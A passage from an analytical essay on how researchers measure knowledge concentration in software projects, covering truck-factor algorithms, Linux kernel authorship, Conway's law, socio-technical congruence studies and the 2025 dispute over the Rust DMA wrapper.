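The formula gives a lot of weight to creating a file. If Ana had never touched the file again and Ben had made all the later changes, she would have remained an author until his tenth change. If many people had made a change or two each, she could have remained an author through 29 changes.

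Avelino and colleagues chose the thresholds using 120 files from six projects, including Linux. They compared the results with git's "blame" command, which shows who last changed each line. About 64 per cent of the authors they identified ranked first by number of lines, and 91 per cent were in the top three. This shows that two ways of reading the commit history mostly agree, but not that the authors understand the files.

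### Removing people one at a time

Once every file has its authors, the algorithm removes the person who is an author of the most files, then the person with the next most, and so on. It stops when fewer than half the files still have an author. The truck factor is the number of people it has removed.

Here is a project with ten files.

| Files | Authors |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Ana |
| 5 | Ana and Ben |
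| 6, 7 | Ben |
| 8 | Ben and Carla |
| 9 | Carla |
| 10 | Dan |

Ana has five files, Ben four, Carla two and Dan one. The algorithm removes Ana first, which leaves files 1 to 4 without an author. Six of the ten files still have an author, so it continues. Removing Ben does the same to files 5, 6 and 7. Only three files now have an author, so the algorithm stops, and the truck factor is 2.

This is a greedy method, meaning it makes the best-looking choice at each step without checking whether another combination would do better. It's fast, but it can overestimate the truck factor. For example, a developer who shares every file with a colleague may have the longest list of files. The algorithm would then remove that developer first and add one to the truck factor, even though no file had lost its last author.

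The 50 per cent limit also rests on an assumption by Avelino and colleagues that a project would face serious delays, or probably close, if its remaining authors covered less than half of its files. All files count equally, so a file that every user depends on has the same weight as one that hardly anybody runs.

### Most projects depend on one or two people

Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular GitHub projects written in six programming languages, leaving out those with relatively few developers, commits or files. Even so, 45 projects had a truck factor of 1 and another 42 had a truck factor of 2, together making up 65 per cent of the sample.

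Linux had the highest, at 57. The next was Faker, a program that generates made-up data for testing, with 23. The PHP programming language had 18, and git had 12.

The figure for Linux leaves out all the drivers because Avelino and colleagues reasoned that they are optional and that the kernel doesn't depend on them. They had good reason to worry about optional code, because it can greatly change the result. Homebrew, which installs software on Mac computers, includes thousands of short recipes, each for installing a different program. More than 5,000 people had contributed to Homebrew by July 2015. Its truck factor was 250 with the recipes and 2 without them.

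Both of Homebrew's figures are useful, but for different questions. Losing the two main authors would threaten the program that runs the recipes, even though hundreds of other people knew how to write recipes. Similarly, leaving out drivers makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the kernel would survive, but less sense for someone whose computer needs a particular driver. Drivers make up nearly half of the kernel's files.

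### Why many developers rejected the estimates

In the summer of 2015, Avelino and colleagues posted public questions on GitHub asking the projects' developers what they thought. They received usable answers from 62 projects, with at least one answer per project from a top-ten contributor.

| Answer | Are these people the main developers? | Would the project be in trouble without them? |
|---|---|---|
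| Agree | 31 | 24 |
| Partly agree | 18 | 6 |
| Disagree | 9 | 27 |
| Unclear | 4 | 5 |

The developers mostly accepted the list of names, but more of them rejected the truck factor than fully accepted it. Developers from 27 projects disagreed with it. Those from six projects gave no reason, and those from the other 21 said that other people could take over. Two projects had already lost their main author and carried on.

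These answers contradict the estimate less than they seem to. An author may be the only person who knows a file today, even if ten others could learn it next month. The truck factor counts the people whose knowledge would need replacing, but doesn't measure how hard it would be to replace. The developers may also have been too optimistic. Few people would want to say publicly that their project depends on them, or that nobody could replace a colleague.

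Among the developers who disputed the names, those from six projects said that other people had since taken over from the listed authors. A developer of Kivy, a toolkit for building apps, called the analysis "biased on capital (existing files) rather than activity (current commits)". A developer of the programming language Clojure said that even the original author has to approach old enough code "with essentially fresh eyes". On this view, the formula can give too high a truck factor by counting people who have forgotten the code.

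When the researchers asked what would reduce the damage from losing a main author, developers mentioned documentation 36 times, an active community 15 times, and automatic tests and readable code 10 times each. A developer of libGDX, a toolkit for making games, thought that the real danger was losing a project's institutional memory, and that no automatic method could measure that memory unless all the project's communication was public.

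### Rival algorithms

In 2015, Valerio Cosentino and colleagues proposed several other ways of deciding who knows a file. The most successful treats a developer's share of the commits as their share of the knowledge. If D people have changed a file, anyone with at least 1/D of the knowledge is a primary developer, and anyone else with at least half that much is a secondary developer. The truck factor is the total number of primary and secondary developers.

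In the earlier example, before Carla's changes, Ana has made 11 of the 23 commits, including the one that created the file, and Ben has made 12. With two developers, the thresholds are 50 per cent for a primary developer and 25 per cent for a secondary one, so Ben is primary, Ana is secondary, and the file's truck factor is 2. To get a figure for a whole project, the method combines each person's knowledge of all the files. The truck factor here is a count of people who know a fair amount, which isn't quite the same as the number who would have to leave before the project was in trouble.

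Peter Rigby and colleagues used git's blame command instead. They counted a line as abandoned when the last person to change it left, and a file as abandoned when at least 90 per cent of its lines were abandoned. To avoid testing every possible group of developers, they tested 1,000 random groups of each size, up to 200 people.

Ferreira and colleagues compared all three methods with what developers of 35 projects thought their truck factor was. Avelino's method exactly matched the developers' figure for 71 per cent of the projects, Cosentino's for 69 per cent and Rigby's for 34 per cent. Avelino's and Cosentino's methods did best on projects that depended on one person.

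| Truck factor according to developers | Projects | Exact matches, Avelino's method | Exact matches, Cosentino's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 to 5 | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The comparison favors Avelino's method. For 20 of the projects, the answer counted as correct came from developers who had seen Avelino's estimate in the 2015 survey and agreed with it, so the method was bound to match. Developers on another seven had corrected the estimate, which guaranteed a miss. Ferreira and colleagues don't think this caused bias, because the projects' main developers had confirmed every answer. But developers on only eight projects gave a figure without seeing one first, and the totals in the table imply that Avelino's method got five of those right.

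The same problem affects the 50 per cent limit. Ferreira and colleagues tried limits from 10 to 100 per cent and found that 50 per cent matched the most answers. But many of the answers were agreements with estimates made at 50 per cent, so that limit was likely to do best.

Rigby's method did badly mainly because it samples groups of developers at random. A sample of 1,000 from more than 113 million possible groups of four will almost certainly miss the four people who matter. For one project, the results of repeated runs differed by as much as 21 developers.

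All three methods can miss people whose importance doesn't show up in the code. Developers of Symfony, a toolkit for building websites, listed 15 key people, including one who ranked only 22nd by number of commits. His colleagues valued his ability to get the community involved in discussions.

Rigby and colleagues also doubted that the truck factor made sense for large projects. They argued that hundreds of developers would never leave at once unless, for example, Google stopped paying for Chrome, so they suggested calling it the "airplane factor". Ferreira and colleagues replied that managers could still use the calculation to identify the key people and the code they knew. That seems right to me, but it means they no longer defend the number as a measure of risk.

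### Different methods, very different numbers

Lisan and Norris (2024), in *Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis*, tested versions of Cosentino's and Rigby's methods on five scientific computing projects. They also asked the main developers how many key people each project had and how many it could lose and still continue successfully, and received replies from developers on four of the projects.

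| Project | Key people | Could lose | Cosentino's method, by lines changed | Cosentino's method, by commits | Rigby's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETSc | 7 | 4 | 28 | no result | no result |
| Hypre | 17 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| LAMMPS | 4 | no answer | 23 | no result | no result |
| NWChem | 4 | 2 | 13 | 7 | no result |

A project that can lose three people has a truck factor of 4, so the commit-based figure for Hypre was close, but the others were much too high. The calculations made the projects look safer than their own developers thought they were, whereas many developers in Avelino's survey had thought the estimates too pessimistic. Part of the error in Rigby's method probably comes from Lisan and Norris running it with only 10 random groups of each size.

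Some newer methods try to account for forgetting. *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that halves the knowledge from a contribution every five months. The tool considers only the last year and a half of commits and marks older files as inactive. This addresses the Kivy developer's complaint, but it also excludes an old driver with one remaining expert from the calculation.

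Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, kept the removal step but replaced DOA with a "degree of expertise", which rises with the number of lines a person has added and falls with the size of the file and the time since the person last changed it. Creating the file still raises the score. The median truck factor among 24 popular projects was 17. Linux scored 604, apparently with drivers included. Rails, a toolkit for building websites, scored 455, compared with 9 in the 2016 study. Rails is very unlikely to have become fifty times as resilient in a decade, so most of the difference must come from the method.

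Cury and Avelino also simulated developers copying code from ChatGPT. In a sample of real files, an average of 39 per cent of the code ChatGPT suggested ended up in the project. They therefore subtracted 39 per cent of the lines developers had added in 10 to 50 per cent of their files. Of 120 recalculated truck factors, 86 fell and one rose, and the lowest figure for Linux was 564. The simulation assumes that developers learn nothing from copied lines, so it tests how sensitive the score is to copying rather than how much developers learn.

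Researchers still disagree about what "bus factor" measures. *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes* (2025) uses the term for the total number of people who have contributed to a project. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) defines a bus factor of 1 as one author making 80 per cent of the commits, and reports one of 165 for Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs. *Exploring Sustainability in Scientific Software through Code Quality & Test Coverage Metrics* (2026) still uses Avelino's method, and sorts 14 scientific projects into nine sustainable and five unsustainable ones by the result. That is a lot to conclude from one number that depends so heavily on the method.

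The finding that most projects depend on very few people has held up better. *Invisible Labor* (2025) cites a 2019 sample in which 57 per cent of projects had a truck factor of 1 and 25 per cent had a truck factor of 2.

The largest count so far, in Mockus's *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026), covers 189.9 million public projects. Mockus defined the truck factor as the smallest number of developers who together made half of a project's commits. The same person often commits under several names and email addresses, which makes a project seem to have more developers than it does. Merging these identities raised the share of projects with a truck factor of 1 from 90.15 to 96.48 per cent.

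Most of these are personal projects, since 84 per cent had only ever had one developer, and it would be odd to call that a dangerous concentration of knowledge. But of the roughly 30 million projects with more than one developer, about 78 per cent had a truck factor of 1. Mockus's merging misses some duplicate identities and sometimes combines different people.

### Who wrote the kernel, file by file

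By any of these methods, the kernel as a whole is in little danger from a single departure, but a high overall truck factor can hide files that only one person knows. In *Measuring and Analyzing Code Authorship in 1+118 Open Source Projects*, Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2019) calculated DOA for every source file in 66 kernel releases from June 2005 to June 2018, this time including drivers.

In the last of these releases, 73 per cent of files had a single author, although Zhou and colleagues found that most files have several maintainers. So for many files, someone other than the author is responsible for the code but hasn't written much of it.

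About 26 per cent of the 15,873 people who had contributed to the kernel were authors of at least one file. This proportion hardly changed over 13 years, while the number of authors grew from 443 to 4,048. Half the authors had three files or fewer, and only 2 per cent had more than 100.

A quarter of the authors shared no file with any other author. Most of these 1,020 people worked on drivers, and 574 of them had only one file. One person was the sole author of 46 driver files. Losing any of these people would barely affect the kernel's truck factor, but it could leave a driver with no one who had written much of it.

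Authorship did become less concentrated. The ten people with the most files accounted for 43 per cent of the kernel's authorship in 2005 and 14 per cent in 2018. In their 2017 study, Avelino and colleagues had reported a steeper fall for Torvalds alone, from 45 to 10 per cent. The later study showed that some of that fall came from faulty records, because Torvalds had imported early versions of the kernel in large commits under his own name, including one whose description mentions five other developers. The researchers therefore discarded that part of the history and the files that came with it.

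The later study also reports a higher proportion of specialists, meaning authors whose files all belong to one subsystem: 76 per cent in the 2018 release, compared with 62 per cent in the earlier study. The difference probably comes from a change in method rather than from developers becoming more specialised. The later study ignores a directory that holds shared definitions for every subsystem, so writing those files no longer makes a developer look like a generalist. Its figure is at least 71 per cent for every release, including those for which the earlier study gave no more than 64 per cent.

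The subsystems differ in how many of their contributors become authors, but much less in how often authors share a file.

| Subsystem | Share of kernel files, 2018 | Contributors who are authors, average over all releases | Files with more than one author, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 46% | 25% | 27% |
| Code for each type of processor | 26% | 34% | 25% |
| Core, including memory management | 7% | 27% | 27% |
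| Networking | 3% | 14% | 31% |
| File systems | 3% | 13% | 26% |
| Miscellaneous | 15% | 14% | 26% |

Avelino and colleagues suggest that processor code has a high proportion of authors because changing it requires specialised knowledge, which discourages occasional contributors. They think networking and file systems attract more people who make one small change and leave. They didn't test this hypothesis.

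The kernel isn't unusual in these respects. In 118 other projects, a median of 21 per cent of developers were authors and 67 per cent of authors were specialists. Under the same definition of a specialist, based on top-level directories, 74 per cent of kernel authors were specialists. Kernel authors shared files with an average of 3.4 other authors, more than authors in most of the other projects did.

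Specialists are most common in drivers, as one would expect, because driver code is self-contained. In the core, only 17 per cent of authors are specialists. Most core authors also write other parts, so they are likely to know something about the code that depends on the core.

More surprisingly, most file system and networking authors are generalists, even though these subsystems have a similar plug-in design. Avelino and colleagues think this is because work on them often requires changes elsewhere. For example, a new file system that stores data across several computers may require adding or changing a network protocol.

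## The case that communication must follow the code's dependencies

Someone writing a file system that spreads data across several computers has to learn about network protocols or find someone who knows them. Otherwise, the code will depend on the network without anyone understanding how. On this view, dividing knowledge is safe only if the people responsible for connected parts talk to each other, however well each knows their own part.

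### Conway's law

The programmer Melvin Conway made the original argument in "How Do Committees Invent?", which claimed that any organisation that designs a system will produce a design whose structure copies the organisation's communication structure. He submitted the paper in 1967 to the *Harvard Business Review*, which rejected it because he hadn't proved his thesis. *Datamation*, a computing magazine, published it in April 1968. Fred Brooks later named the idea "Conway's law" in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects.

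Colyer (2020) summarises the reasoning in *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*. The design of a large system has to be divided among groups before anyone knows much about the system. Where parts designed by different groups have to work together, those groups must communicate to agree on an interface. So wherever two parts of the finished system connect, the people who designed them should be connected too. One group may design several parts, so the organisation can be simpler than the system.

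Conway's best-known example is a group of eight people who had to write two compilers, programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run. Five worked on a compiler for the language COBOL and three on one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

Conway concluded that organising a design team rules out some designs before the work begins, because the people who would have to cooperate on them cannot communicate. This complicates Parnas's advice to choose modules by the design decisions they hide, because a manager may already have divided the staff into teams. Conway recommended keeping organisations small and flexible, since the first design is rarely the best.

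Conway also wrote that large projects tend to go wrong when a system nears the limit of what its first designer can comprehend, and the designer is tempted to hand parts of it to other people. He thought designers should first struggle to make the system comprehensible, because those who delegated too early would lose control of it.

The *Harvard Business Review* had a point, though, because two compilers with matching numbers of phases and authors don't show that the pattern is common. Conway's law also describes what organisations tend to produce. It doesn't establish that a project suffers when its communication and its code don't match, which is what matters for a project as old as the kernel, where most of the design already exists.

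### Calculating who needs to talk to whom

To test whether a mismatch does harm, researchers needed a way to measure it. Cataldo, Wagstrom and colleagues proposed a measure in *Identification of coordination requirements* (2006), using records that most projects already keep. The measure, later known as socio-technical congruence, is the share of the coordination required by the code's dependencies that takes place.

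The required coordination comes from multiplying three matrices:

required coordination = TA × TD × TAᵀ

- TA (task assignment) has a row for each developer and a column for each file, and records which files each developer has changed.
- TD (task dependency) has a row and a column for each file, and records how strongly each pair of files depend on each other.
- TAᵀ is the first matrix again, with its rows and columns swapped.

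The first multiplication goes from each developer to the files that depend on that developer's files. The second goes from those files to the people who change them. The result is a matrix of people against people, with a number above zero wherever two people's work is connected. Congruence is then a simple fraction:

congruence = pairs who need to coordinate and do ÷ pairs who need to coordinate

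Suppose Ana works on file 1, Ben on file 2 and Carla on file 3. Files 1 and 2 depend on each other, and so do files 2 and 3. The required coordination is:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | – | 1 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | – |

Two pairs need to coordinate, Ana with Ben and Ben with Carla. If only Ana and Ben talk, congruence is one half. A conversation between Ana and Carla wouldn't raise it, because the code doesn't require them to coordinate.

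Now suppose Carla starts changing file 1 as well. She shares that file with Ana, so all three pairs now need to coordinate. Ana and Ben are still the only ones who talk, so congruence falls to one third even though nobody is talking less than before.

Researchers can define a dependency in several ways, such as a reference in one file's code to something in another file. Cataldo and his colleagues got better predictions by counting how often two files had changed together in earlier tasks. Two files may rely on the same assumption without either mentioning the other, and a history of joint changes can reveal this. This method can't detect a new dependency until the files have changed together.

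The basic measure treats a pair who exchanged one comment the same as a pair who talked every day. It also leaves out anyone who doesn't change files. In *The Study of Socio-technical Coordination Using A Socio-technical Congruence Model*, Kwan (2011) found that such people can matter a good deal. The study covered e-mail from five members of a team split between Brazil and the United States. Staff who looked after the team's computing environments, and had no programming tasks, communicated with the developers more than the managers or testers did. About 35 per cent of the threads brought in somebody who wasn't among the original recipients, often because that person knew something the others didn't. In the kernel, the measure would miss maintainers who write no code, though much of the communication between subsystems passes through them.

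### Congruence and the time taken to finish a change

The best evidence that congruence helps comes from two companies. *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) examined a new data storage system and a more mature program that ran inside cars. The productivity figures for the storage system repeat results the group had published in 2008, while the car software was a new test.

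| | Data storage system | Car software |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 39 months | 65 months |
| Developers | 114, in 8 teams | 380, in 37 teams |
| Sites | 3, in North America | 8, in Europe and India |
| Size | About 5 million lines | About 7 million lines |
| Completed change requests | 8,257 | 4,170 |

For each change request, a unit of work such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, the researchers calculated which pairs of people needed to coordinate and compared this with several signs of coordination. In both projects, they checked whether the two people were on the same team and whether they worked at the same site. In the storage project, they also checked whether both had commented on the request and whether they had discussed it in the company's chat channels. Three people who didn't know the research questions read the chat logs to identify these discussions.

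Working in the same team or building gives people an opportunity to talk, but doesn't show that they did. The comments and chat logs are closer to a record of actual coordination, although they leave out conversations in the corridor.

Cataldo and Herbsleb then used a regression to relate congruence to how many days a request took. They counted only the time when somebody was working on the request, and controlled for the number of files changed, the teams' workload, the developers' experience and whether they worked in different places. Higher congruence went with faster completion in both projects, on every measure. Adding team and site congruence improved the model's fit (adjusted R²) by 6 per cent for the storage system and 14 per cent for the car software.

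Each measure had a fairly small effect. Together, they ranked second in importance among the factors that reduced completion time in the storage project and third in the car project, behind various kinds of experience. A developer who already knew the files, or had worked with the same colleagues before, was likely to finish sooner regardless of these measures.

These results don't prove that more communication would have sped up the work. A request that stays within one team may simply be easier than one that involves three, and the number of files is only a rough guide to difficulty. This problem is worst for the team and site measures and less serious for comments and chat. Difficult requests probably attract more discussion and also take longer, which would tend to hide any benefit of communication.

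### Congruence and failures

The same researchers looked at which files developers later had to change to fix defects. For the storage system, they used defects reported after release. Defects in the finished car software were rare because they could lead to a recall, so the researchers used defects that engineers found when testing the whole system in a real car.

Files whose developers had higher team congruence were less likely to need such a fix. In the storage project, the estimated probability was 18.6 per cent lower at the highest observed congruence (0.421) than at the lowest (0.156). In the car project, it was 7.6 per cent lower at a congruence of 0.891 than at 0.009.

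The structure of the code mattered much more. The researchers measured how densely a file's neighbours, the files that tended to change with it, were connected to each other. Going from the lowest density to the highest reduced the estimated probability of a fix by 71.6 per cent in the storage project and 90.4 per cent in the car project. On these figures, a manager worried about defects should pay attention to who talks to whom, but more to the code's structure.

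The storage system had 27 main components, each assigned to a single team, which is roughly what Parnas recommended. Yet dependencies still crossed component boundaries. The highest congruence score for any file was 0.421, meaning that in a typical task on that file, fewer than half of the pairs of people who needed to coordinate were on the same team.

Team congruence, the share of coordination needs that fell within a team, declined significantly over the life of both projects, a storage system and car software. Cataldo and Herbsleb concluded that the benefits of dividing a system into modules diminish as it matures. The people who needed to coordinate also kept changing. In an average month, a developer on the storage system needed to coordinate with about 27 others, including about three who hadn't been among them the month before. For the car software, the figures were 26 and five. In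 some months, more than 30 per cent of a developer's coordination needs were new.

Some of the new needs involved people in different teams whose work hadn't been connected for at least three months. An organisation chart can't keep up with such changes, and the MAINTAINERS file doesn't show which areas have recently begun to affect one another. *Development Bursts, Socio-Technical Congruence, and Delivery* criticises most research on congruence for treating it as slow to change, when software development doesn't proceed that smoothly.

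A few developers handled the changes much better than the rest. In the storage project, 18 people made half of all the modifications. Their tasks crossed team boundaries more often than other people's, and over time they became good at using comments and chat to reach the right colleagues. The other developers used the same tools but never achieved high congruence. When one of those 18 people leaves, the project loses their knowledge of both the code and whom to ask. A truck factor based on counting files per author doesn't measure the gap in knowing whom to ask.

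### Why successful builds sometimes had less communication

Kwan, Schröter and Damian got much less encouraging results at IBM in *Does Socio-Technical Congruence Have an Effect on Software Build Success?* (2011). They studied the development of Rational Team Concert, a program that helps developers work together. IBM's developers used the program to build its next version, so it recorded their tasks, changes and comments in one place. The project had 151 contributors at seven active sites.

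The researchers wanted to know whether congruence made a build more likely to succeed. A build turns the source code into a working program and runs tests on it, so it can fail if people's changes are incompatible. Kwan's thesis, which covers the same project, describes 191 builds over a year. Of these, 122 were continuous builds and 55 were nightly builds, both of which combined one site's latest changes with stable components from elsewhere. The other 14 were integration builds, which combined the latest work from every site and often failed.

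Congruence was related to success only for certain types of build, and in some situations builds with higher congruence were less likely to succeed. Many builds succeeded with a congruence of zero. Kwan and colleagues also calculated the gap between how much coordination a pair needed and how much took place. They expected larger gaps in failed builds, but found them in successful ones.

One likely reason is that people communicate when something goes wrong. Two developers who know that their changes fit together may have nothing to discuss, while a long exchange of comments can be a sign of trouble. The measure doesn't distinguish developers who neglected to talk from those who had no need to.

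The study also counted only comments on tasks, although the developers used instant messages, the phone and face-to-face conversation as well. The team did encourage people to summarise private discussions in a comment. The developers' software also notified them of changes to tasks they were following, so they could learn what a colleague was doing without either person writing anything to the other. Kwan and colleagues' findings are therefore good evidence against using congruence as a general score for how well a team is working, but weaker evidence that developers can safely ignore one another.

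### Organisational structure and failures in Windows Vista

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) examined where the people who worked on each part of Windows Vista stood in Microsoft's hierarchy, rather than whether particular pairs of people talked. They studied 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the operating system, built from more than 50 million lines of code.

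They calculated eight measures for each binary, and expected quality to suffer in the following circumstances.

| Measure | Expected to be bad for quality |
|---|---|
| Engineers | Many people have edited the code |
| Former engineers | Many of the people who edited it have left the company |
| Edits | People have edited it very often |
| Level of ownership | Only a manager high in the hierarchy oversees at least three quarters of the edits |
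| Size of the owner's group | That manager's group is a large part of the wider organisation |
| Edits from the main organisation | A small share of the edits come from the organisation that owns the binary |
| Editors from the owner's group | Few of the people editing the code belong to that manager's group |
| Organisations involved | Several organisations each make more than 10 per cent of the edits |

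In Nagappan and colleagues' example, 32 engineers have edited a binary 250 times. One manager's group of seven made 190 of those edits, or 76 per cent, so the binary has a clear owner fairly low in the hierarchy. That is a good sign, but it is a bad sign that only five of the 32 engineers belong to the owner's group. They included several overlapping measures because one very active engineer can make a binary's ownership look more concentrated than it is.

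They used the measures to build a model that predicted which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release. They fitted it to a random two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, repeating this 50 times. On average, 87 per cent of the binaries it flagged were prone to failure (precision), and it flagged 84 per cent of all failure-prone binaries (recall). They then compared it with models based on more traditional measures, using all the binaries.

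| Basis of the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational model did best on both. The model based on code changes also counted edits, so counting edits alone doesn't explain the organisational model's advantage. But the organisational model had eight measures, while the one based on earlier bugs had only one, so the comparison wasn't entirely even. All eight measures improved the predictions, which makes it hard to say which mattered most, or whether a concentrated share of the edits would help on its own.

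Nagappan and colleagues didn't measure communication. They assumed that people further apart in a company are more likely to misunderstand each other. That is reasonable, but code that needs contributions from several organisations may also be intrinsically harder to get right, so moving everyone who works on it into one department wouldn't necessarily reduce the failures.

The study also found that a binary carried over from an earlier version of Windows had an average of 31 engineers working on it for Vista. Only two of them had changed the same binary for the previous release, Windows Server 2003. Most of the others must have learned the code from those two, from documents or by reading it.

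### How open-source projects depart from the pattern

Kernel developers work for many companies and have no common chain of managers, so nobody could calculate most of the Vista measures for them. Conway's law still predicts that developers in such projects, who are scattered around the world and seldom meet, will produce code with relatively few connections between its parts.

Alan MacCormack, Carliss Baldwin and John Rusnak tested this prediction in a 2012 paper. They compared pairs of programs that do the same job, such as two spreadsheets, one made by a company and the other by an open-source community. For each program, they calculated the average share of the code that a change to one part could affect, directly or through a chain of dependencies. If file A depends on file B and B depends on file C, a change to C can affect all three. In every pair, that share was smaller for the open-source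 program.

This supports Conway, but the code may shape the organisation instead. If Torvalds was right that open-source development depends on modular code, programs with tangled code would attract few volunteers and rarely become successful enough for researchers to study. The researchers had only a few pairs, and couldn't separate an organisation's influence on its code from the code's influence on who joins.

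In the broadest review of the evidence, *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) examined 142 studies of whether ties between people match the technical dependencies in their work. These ties could be communication, a shared workplace or a shared employer. Among studies that described companies and industries, 70 per cent strongly supported the hypothesis, 22 per cent partly supported it and 8 per cent didn't support it. Among those that described open collaborative projects, mostly software projects, 56 per cent didn't support it.

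The two findings are compatible, because an open-source program can have fewer dependencies than its commercial rival and still have many dependencies between people with no recognisable tie. Some of the difference may also come from which ties researchers count. Developers of an open-source program often have different employers and live in different countries, so a researcher who looks for a shared employer or office will almost by definition find a mismatch.

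Colfer and Baldwin think organisations match ties between people to technical dependencies because it saves mental effort: each person has to keep track of only the few colleagues whose work affects theirs. Digital tools provide other ways to coordinate, so open projects can do without some of these ties. In the kernel, anyone can read the mailing lists and the reasons given for each commit, and linux-next exposes conflicts between repositories whose maintainers may never have spoken. A developer can learn a great deal about a neighbouring subsystem just by reading, and a record of who wrote to whom would not show this.

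In their review, Colfer and Baldwin also warn companies against organising themselves too closely around the current design of their product, because they can fail to notice when a competitor finds a better way to put the parts together. In fast-changing industries, they recommend that a company understand more than it makes itself. The central part of the kernel has a similar arrangement, since most of its authors also write code elsewhere.

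In *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021) carried out the test most relevant to the kernel. They followed 25 large open-source projects over time and measured congruence, the extent to which developers who worked on the same file or on related files communicated with each other. They found no relationship between congruence and either the number of bugs or the amount of code that developers added or rewrote (churn).

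This casts serious doubt on whether Cataldo and Herbsleb's results apply to the kernel. The benefit they found may exist only inside companies, where developers can't so easily follow work in other teams, or only in the two projects they chose. In open-source projects, at least, counting messages between developers who work on connected files doesn't seem to reveal which code has problems. Particular failures to agree could still do a lot of damage without showing up in an average over thousands of files.

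### The dispute over Rust and the DMA layer

In January 2025, kernel developers argued bitterly about code in one maintainer's area that depended on code in another's. Almost all of the kernel is written in C. Since 2022 it has also included some code in Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects many common memory-handling mistakes. A Rust driver still has to use the services that the rest of the kernel provides in C.

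One of those services is direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device such as a graphics card read and write the computer's memory without involving the processor in every step. A driver requests a region of memory from the DMA layer that both the device and the processor can use, and must release it correctly afterwards. Abdiel Janulgue proposed a Rust wrapper around the DMA layer's C functions. Rust drivers could call this wrapper, and the compiler would check that they followed many of the rules.

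Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the DMA code, rejected the patch. It didn't change any of his files, and the wrapper belonged in a separate directory for Rust code. Danilo Krummrich, another Rust developer, pointed this out and said that the Rust developers would maintain the wrapper themselves.

Hellwig objected to having a second language in the kernel at all. He thought the kernel had survived for so long because it had no internal boundaries. A developer who improves a C function can find and update every use of it, in any subsystem, in the same series of patches. Once some of those uses are in Rust, a developer who knows only C can no longer make the whole change alone. Hellwig thought Rust developers who wanted to use his interface should handle the mismatch between Rust and C inside their own drivers.

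The Rust developers answered that this would make matters worse, because every driver would need its own version of the same delicate code, and a change to the C functions would break every version instead of one wrapper. They asked Hellwig to treat the wrapper as he would any other driver that used his code. He would be free to change the C functions, and they would update the wrapper to match.

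Both sides had a reasonable view of the dependency. The Rust developers wanted an interface like those Parnas described, so that people on either side wouldn't need to understand each other's work. Hellwig didn't believe this separation would last, because the kernel's internal interfaces change often and the person changing one normally repairs whatever breaks. If the people who promised to catch up with those changes lose interest, somebody else will be left with a broken wrapper and several drivers that rely on it.

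Torvalds settled the question in February. He told Hellwig that no maintainer had to accept Rust code in their own area or pay attention to it elsewhere, but that maintainers who ignored it would have no say in it. Maintainers couldn't forbid others to use their C interfaces. Those who wanted to influence the Rust wrappers could get involved and share responsibility for them.

Socio-technical congruence would have been a poor guide to this dispute. When it began, the wrapper was new and had never changed together with the C files, so a calculation based on past changes would have shown no dependency. A later calculation might have shown one, but by then Hellwig and the Rust developers had exchanged so many messages that they would have been rated as coordinating successfully. They understood the technical connection but disagreed about who should take on the extra work it created, and more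 communication didn't settle that. Someone with authority over both sides had to make a decision.

Hellwig stopped maintaining the DMA code soon afterwards, and Marek Szyprowski took over. The wrapper became part of version 6.15 that spring, with its own entry in the MAINTAINERS file. That entry lists Robin Murphy, who also reviews the C code, as a reviewer, so at least one person should hear about changes to both the C and Rust code.

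## Whether ownership records show who understands the code

Robin Murphy is listed for both the C and the Rust DMA code, but that doesn't establish that he reads the patches to either or could explain how the two fit together. People who think the kernel's arrangement scales, is fragile or depends on communication all rely on records of who is listed, who committed and who reviewed. Researchers have checked these records against each other and against what developers say they know.

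### Listed maintainers who leave no trace

In January 2021, Corbet compared the MAINTAINERS file with the git history. For each entry, he used a script to look for any sign that the listed maintainers had worked on its files by writing a patch, passing one on, or adding a "Reviewed-by" or "Acked-by" tag. Of the 2,280 entries, 367 had no maintainer or had one who had never appeared in the history. The file had grown from the 2,088 entries that Duda (2019) counted 17 months earlier in *Status of Subsystems*.

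Many of the 367 entries cover hardware that hardly anyone still uses, such as the Palm Treo phone and floppy drives on Arm computers. Corbet thought developers could simply remove much of this code. To find more worrying cases, he searched for areas with at least 50 commits in the past year but no listed maintainer who had been active there in the past six months, and found 30.

| What Corbet found | Areas | Example |
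|---|---|---|
| The entry covers too many files, or no longer describes a separate area | 2 | An entry that includes every DMA driver, although another maintainer looks after them |
| The listed maintainer is a company's group address | 3 | Dialog Semiconductor drivers |
| The entry is out of date and somebody else does the work | 8 | The I2C driver for Nvidia's Tegra chips |
| Nobody seems to be in charge | 17 | The framebuffer layer, an old system for drawing on the screen |

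So 13 of the 30 were false alarms, and at least two of the other 17 areas also had somebody looking after them. Wolfram Sang was maintaining the I2C host drivers because nobody else had volunteered. A reader who worked on the media subsystem pointed out that Niklas Söderlund, the listed maintainer of a Renesas video driver, had committed to it in November 2020. Söderlund had added "+renesas" to his email address on the commit, so the script treated the two addresses as different people. Another reader realised that the script must have missed their work too, because they signed patches with an address other than the one in the MAINTAINERS file.

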